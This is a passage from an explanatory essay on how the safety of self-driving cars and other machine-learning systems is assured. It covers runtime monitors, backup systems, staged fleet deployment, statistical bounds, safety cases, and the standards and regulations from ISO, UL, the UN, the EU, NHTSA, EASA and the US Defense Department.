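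Giving the monitor its own sensor helps, but a simple sensor may mistake a plastic bag for a pedestrian, which gives engineers a reason to make the monitor slower to act. In March 2018, an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg in Tempe, Arizona. Because of concern about false alarms, Uber had programmed the car to delay hard braking for one second after it detected an emergency.

The other objection is that shutting down is not always safe. If the delivery robot's main software fails in the middle of the road, cutting the motor leaves it in front of the next car. Koopman and Wagner propose a backup that only has to make a short trip to safety, such as pulling over. It doesn't need to be extremely reliable because it runs so briefly. Suppose a car's main system fails once in 1,000 hours, and its backup fails once in 10,000 hours of running and needs 30 seconds to pull over. The chance that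 the backup fails during those 30 seconds is about one in 1.2 million, so both fail together about once in 1.2 billion hours. Testers could support the two failure rates with 3,000 and 30,000 hours of testing without a failure.

This calculation assumes that the backup always starts and is not damaged by whatever stopped the main system. If the backup fails to take over in one handover in 1,000, the pair fails once in a million hours.

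Even a stop that is safe for one car can cause problems when many cars in a fleet make it. On 20 December 2025, a power cut put out traffic lights across much of San Francisco. Waymo's cars sent requests for remote staff to confirm that it was safe to cross, the requests piled up, and some cars blocked junctions while they waited. Another British paper summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, from October 2026, suggests considering new requirements for what a car does when expected remote support doesn't arrive.

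The best evidence for monitors comes from fighter jets, where the problem is simpler than in traffic. Since 2014, some American F-16s have carried a system that predicts when the aircraft is about to hit the ground and pulls it up at the last moment. It has saved more than ten pilots, several of whom had lost consciousness. But the ground is fixed and mapped, and pulling up is nearly always right. A car's monitor has to detect moving people and vehicles first, and braking hard can cause a rear-end collision.

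### Releasing a few at first

In a staged deployment, a company starts with a few vehicles in an easy place and adds more vehicles and places if the safety record is good. This makes choosing tests less of a problem, because vehicles on real streets encounter situations in their real proportions, including ones nobody has listed. The approach relies on serious faults appearing while the fleet is still small.

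A company can use the 3/n bound to judge how quickly to expand its fleet. If the first stage covers n miles without a serious crash, the rate of serious crashes could still be as high as 3/n per mile. At that rate, a second stage would average 30 serious crashes if it were ten times as long as the first, or six if it were twice as long. In practice, the company would probably stop after the first few, so the harm depends on how soon somebody notices a pattern. Early detection is more urgent after an update, which can put the same new fault into every car at once.

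Unlike the passengers, the people crossing in front of the car haven't chosen to take part. Test drivers, low speeds and small areas reduce the risk to them without removing it. A company can defend the remaining risk more easily if it already has good evidence that its cars are about as safe as the traffic they join, because otherwise it is exposing the public to that risk in order to measure it.

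American regulators now grant exemptions in stages. *AV Framework Updates and Request for Comments on Interim Guidance* (2026) describes how the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road safety regulator, handles vehicles that don't meet all the existing standards. The agency used to set one fixed list of conditions for the whole life of an exempted vehicle. Since June 2025, it can first permit limited operations and then change the permission as the technology develops, so its first review can concentrate on what the vehicle can do now. A self-driving car that meets the existing standards needs no exemption and doesn't go through these stages.

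For monitoring, the regulator, NHTSA, relies on companies to report crashes. It received 517 reports involving automated driving systems between June and the end of 2025, and 787 involving driver-assistance systems. Its contacts with companies contributed to seven formal investigations and prompted seven recalls by July 2026, which is reasonable evidence that reporting leads to repairs. The reports can't show whether the cars are becoming safer, because they don't include total miles driven, and because in June 2025 NHTSA stopped collecting reports of some kinds of crash that seldom led to further action. They may also omit dangerous driving that doesn't cause a crash, such as passing a stopped school bus without hitting anyone.

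Companies can get earlier warnings from safety performance indicators, which cover near misses and risky behaviour as well as crashes. GlobalAutoRegs summarises a European Commission study that tested several indicators on American recordings containing 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes. The distance to the vehicle ahead separated crashes from normal driving with a score of 0.883, which means it ranks a randomly chosen crash as more dangerous than a randomly chosen stretch of normal driving 88% of the time.

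Even so, an engineer relying on this indicator would receive many false alarms. With typical bell-shaped distributions, a threshold that catches 80% of crashes would also flag about 20% of normal driving. If one recording in 10,000 contains a crash, the threshold would flag about 2,500 recordings for every crash it caught. The indicator is more useful for detecting that a whole fleet has started following too closely after an update.

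Engineers can also use experience in service to estimate how often new kinds of event will occur. Alan Turing and his colleague I. J. Good developed a way to do this during the Second World War. The chance that the next observation is of a new kind is roughly the number of kinds seen exactly once, divided by the number of observations. If a fleet has met 40 kinds of odd event exactly once in 100,000 trips, about one trip in 2,500 will bring a new kind. The estimate assumes that the next trips resemble the earlier ones, so it doesn't apply to a new city. It also can't predict whether the car will handle the new event well.

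### Putting the argument in writing

A safety case organizes this evidence to support a stated claim. For the robot, the claim might be that it crosses streets within its domain without unreasonable risk. Three smaller claims could support it: the robot leaves the road safely when rain starts, the monitor stops it at the kerb whenever a car is due, and the main software rarely stalls halfway across. The model checker's proof supports the second claim, and thousands of clean crossings support the third.

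A reviewer might then notice that the proof assumes the radar detects every car, but no evidence shows that it does. More crossings might never have revealed this gap, because the main software's camera could have prevented accidents whenever the radar failed. The best reason to write a safety case is to find assumptions like this.

The whole argument can be much less certain than the separate claims it depends on. If it needs ten independent claims, each with a 95% chance of being true, the chance that all ten are true is only about 60%. People have proposed ways to calculate confidence in more complicated arguments, but Patrick Graydon and Michael Holloway at NASA showed that these methods can give implausible answers.

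A safety case can also convince the people who write it that an unsafe system is safe. In 2006, a British Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire and exploded over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people aboard. A safety case completed shortly before had missed the hazard. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review found a widespread assumption that the aircraft was safe anyway because it had flown for 30 years. Leveson, who had studied whether separately written programs fail together, argued that asking engineers to show that a system is safe encourages them to look for supporting evidence. She thought they should try to show that it is unsafe instead.

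Whether anyone can test a safety case depends largely on how its claims are worded. Data could show that "the radar misses at most one approaching car in 10,000" is false, but "the radar is adequate" is too vague to test. Suppose a robot's safety case predicts ten monitor interventions in 10,000 hours and the fleet records 40 over the same period. Chance is very unlikely to explain the difference, so before anyone is hurt, the engineers know that a claim is wrong or that conditions have changed. Claims about rare failures are harder to test. A claim of one death in a billion hours is just as precise, but no fleet will soon operate for enough hours to check it.

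### What the standards require

The table shows what the main documents ask for in late 2026.

| Document | Number of tests | Failure rate | Written argument |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO 26262 (faults in vehicle electronics) | None | For random hardware faults only | Required |
| ISO 21448 (vehicles that fail without a fault) | Manufacturer sets its own target | Manufacturer sets its own limit | Required |
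| UL 4600 (autonomous products) | None | None | Required |
| ISO/PAS 8800 (AI in vehicles) | None | None | Required for the AI parts |
| UN rules on automated driving | None | None, but a comparison with a human driver | Required |
| US federal rules on automated driving | Not yet written | Not yet written | Not required |
| European aviation guidance on machine learning | None | Existing aircraft targets still apply | Evidence about data, training and use |
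| US Defense Department guidebook | None | None | Recommended |

ISO 26262, whose second edition dates from 2018, ranks each hazard by how severe the harm could be, how often the situation arises, and whether the driver could prevent the harm. A driverless car can't get a lower ranking on the third factor because it has no driver to step in. At the strictest level, random hardware faults must violate a safety goal less than once in 100 million hours. The standard sets no such limit for software, which doesn't wear out and fail at random as hardware does, and instead recommends development methods and coverage measures such as MC/DC.

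A car can also fail when every part works as designed, for example if low sun hides a pedestrian from its camera. ISO 21448, published in 2022, addresses such failures. Engineers following it classify scenarios by whether they are known and whether they are hazardous, and work to reduce both the known and the unknown hazardous ones. They also set and justify their own limit for acceptable risk, and work out how much testing would support it. Two companies can therefore justify different limits.

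The standard UL 4600, which the American safety organisation UL first published in 2020, centres on the safety case. It lists many things that the argument must address and requires indicators that can show during operation when a claim has become false. The lists remind engineers of hazards that other people have thought of. A company can follow the standard without meeting any particular accident rate.

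ISO/PAS 8800, published in 2024, extends the two ISO standards to learned components. It covers matters such as whether training data match the conditions of use, and developers who follow it must argue that the remaining errors don't create unreasonable risk. All four standards are voluntary unless a law or contract requires them.

### The UN rules

The first global rules for fully automated driving came to a vote in Geneva on 24 June 2026. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) reports that they set common safety requirements and a shared validation method. There are two texts because countries belong to two different agreements.

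UN Regulation 185 is for countries that approve each type of vehicle before sale and recognise one another's approvals. It is not yet in force. On 30 July, the United Nations (2026) notified the member countries that the regulation would count as adopted unless more than a fifth of them objected within six months, so it can take effect at the end of January 2027 at the earliest. The other text, Global Technical Regulation 26, which the United States voted for, has no direct legal force. Each country starts its own process for taking all or part of it into national law, or gives notice that it can't (NHTSA, 2026).

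Both texts require a safety case. According to Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026), manufacturers must show that the system is at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver, rather than follow fixed test procedures. They also need an audited safety management system, meaning the organisation and working methods they use to control risk. GlobalAutoRegs' *Draft Guidance and Interpretation Document for the ADS Regulations* includes a report of a March meeting at which Japan's representative said that the rules rely more on safety management, the safety case and monitoring in service than on strict pass-or-fail tests.

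Testing remains part of the evidence. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) describes the draft's use of simulation, track tests and road tests, and notes that authorities may demand demonstrations, audits or more tests. An amendment proposed in June, which GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) summarises, would make manufacturers document the limits of each set of simulation tools and describe how the car responds to a failure, for example by using a backup of a different design.

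The comparison with a careful driver is loosely defined. Proposed guidance on GlobalAutoRegs would let manufacturers explain how they apply it, use several approaches, and choose among them without presuming that one is better. This flexibility makes sense for very different vehicles, but it also makes approvals hard to compare. If one company compared its car's crash rate with that of a population of drivers, and another compared its car's braking with a simulated driver's, nobody could tell from the approvals which car was safer.

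Much therefore depends on the reviewer. At the January meeting, Switzerland asked whether the rule on the competence of approval authorities also applied to countries that accept another authority's approval. The United Kingdom replied that it applied only to the authority that grants the approval. A manufacturer with a weak argument thus has an incentive to look for a lenient authority, and the countries that accept the approval may have less expertise to spot the weakness.

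The people who wrote the rules were still working on them in October 2026. A British paper on GlobalAutoRegs found requirements with no matching provision for assessment, and assessment provisions with no matching requirement. Japan proposed a review of the rules for end-to-end systems because it is hard to see how these systems make decisions, reproduce their behaviour and find the cause of an accident. The Netherlands suggested managing AI through a company's processes for data, training and updates, so that each model update would not need a new approval. This would make updates much easier, but it would leave the company to decide whether mileage from the old model still counts as evidence for the new one, a question on which Littlewood urged great caution.

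Stefano Ammirati of the FIA, the international motoring federation, called the UN rules the beginning of an evolving framework rather than a "definitive validation" of the technology. That is about right, because an approval would mean that a reviewer accepted a manufacturer's case, with all its assumptions, for one version of the system.

Some countries have gone further on their own. China published a mandatory standard on 30 July 2026. According to GlobalAutoRegs, it applies to new vehicle types from July 2027 and to all types from July 2028. China's representative told the January meeting that the national rules would add more detailed provisions to the UN draft. The European Union has had rules for approving fully automated vehicles since 2022. According to EUR-Lex, they cover safety management, traffic scenarios, validation and reporting on vehicles in use.

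The European rules also suggest a limit of one death per ten million hours of operation, though manufacturers may use a different measure if they can justify it. By the 3/n bound, supporting that limit with driving data takes 30 million hours without a death, or about three and a half years for 1,000 cars driving day and night. A manufacturer applying for its first approval would have to argue that it meets the limit without such a record.

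### Tests that everyone can repeat

In the United States, by contrast, federal car safety standards have traditionally specified a requirement and a test, and manufacturers certify their own cars. In March 2026, NHTSA announced that it would begin writing performance requirements for automated driving systems. By law, these requirements must be practicable and stated in objective terms, with objective test procedures. The agency expects to identify particular driving skills and test them repeatably.

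Repeatable tests make it harder for a company or a regulator to manipulate the result, but they let engineers over-fit the software to a fixed scene. The regulator could instead publish a range of scenes and draw a new one for each run, but then luck would affect who passes. A car that fails in 1% of the scenes has about a 55% chance of completing 59 runs without a failure.

The requirement for objective tests is also easier to meet for braking than for judgement. A test can measure whether a car stops within 40 metres, but it is much harder to specify when a car should stop waiting behind a broken-down van.

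Federal rules remain incomplete. Inside Global Tech (2026) reports that several bills in Congress could provide a national framework. NHTSA, the federal regulator, has proposed removing requirements that make little sense without a driver, such as those for clearing the windscreen. Legal 500's *NHTSA Closes Out 2026 With Major AV, Tire And Recall Initiatives* (2026) also reports a proposal from 23 October to change lighting rules and standardise optional blue-green lamps that mark a car as automated. These changes would make driverless designs easier to sell, but they wouldn't measure how well the software drives.

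The agency is also preparing new voluntary guidance, which may include one chapter on safety cases and another on testing. GlobalAutoRegs lists 31 July 2027 as the current deadline for comments. An American company may write a safety case to satisfy investors, insurers or a foreign regulator, but no federal rule on automated driving requires one.

### Aviation and the military

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency's 2024 guidance covers machine learning that assists people or works alongside them, and leaves more independent systems for later. It concentrates on models whose weights are fixed before approval. Developers must define the conditions in which the model will work, show that their data represent those conditions, keep separate data for testing, and check that small changes in the input don't cause large changes in the output. The agency followed the guidance with a formal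 proposal for detailed specifications in November 2025.

The aircraft's ordinary safety targets still apply, and good test data alone won't show that they are met. If a network classifies a million independent pictures without a mistake, the 95% upper confidence limit on its error rate is three per million. At ten pictures a second in flight, that rate would allow an error about every nine hours. The rest of the aircraft has to prevent single errors from causing harm, for example by comparing several pictures or using a separate sensor. The developers must also show that the errors don't occur together.

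The Department of Defense's 2025 guidebook offers advice to people who test military systems, but it is not a directive. It notes that removing the operator shifts responsibility for safety from the user to the designer, developer and tester. It recommends first breaking a mission and the system into parts. Testers then test in repeated rounds, from early simulation to tests after the military has accepted the system, and combine the evidence. They use live tests with real equipment together with simulated people and machines.

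The guidebook lists 15 challenges and 29 methods, including formal verification, adversarial testing, runtime assurance and assurance cases (another name for safety cases), so the department evidently doesn't expect any single method to provide enough evidence. The guidebook also recommends task-based certification, which would let a commander use a system for the jobs it has proved able to do. For example, a robot might be certified to carry supplies along a fenced road before it is certified to cross a public one.

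Performance growth curves, another of the 29 methods, track how a system improves as testing continues and can show whether development is going well. If testers extend such a curve to failures too rare to have appeared, the objection to Butler and Finelli's fitted curves applies here too, because nobody has checked the curve's shape in that range. The assurance case then has to state how far the measurements go and what supports the claim beyond that point.
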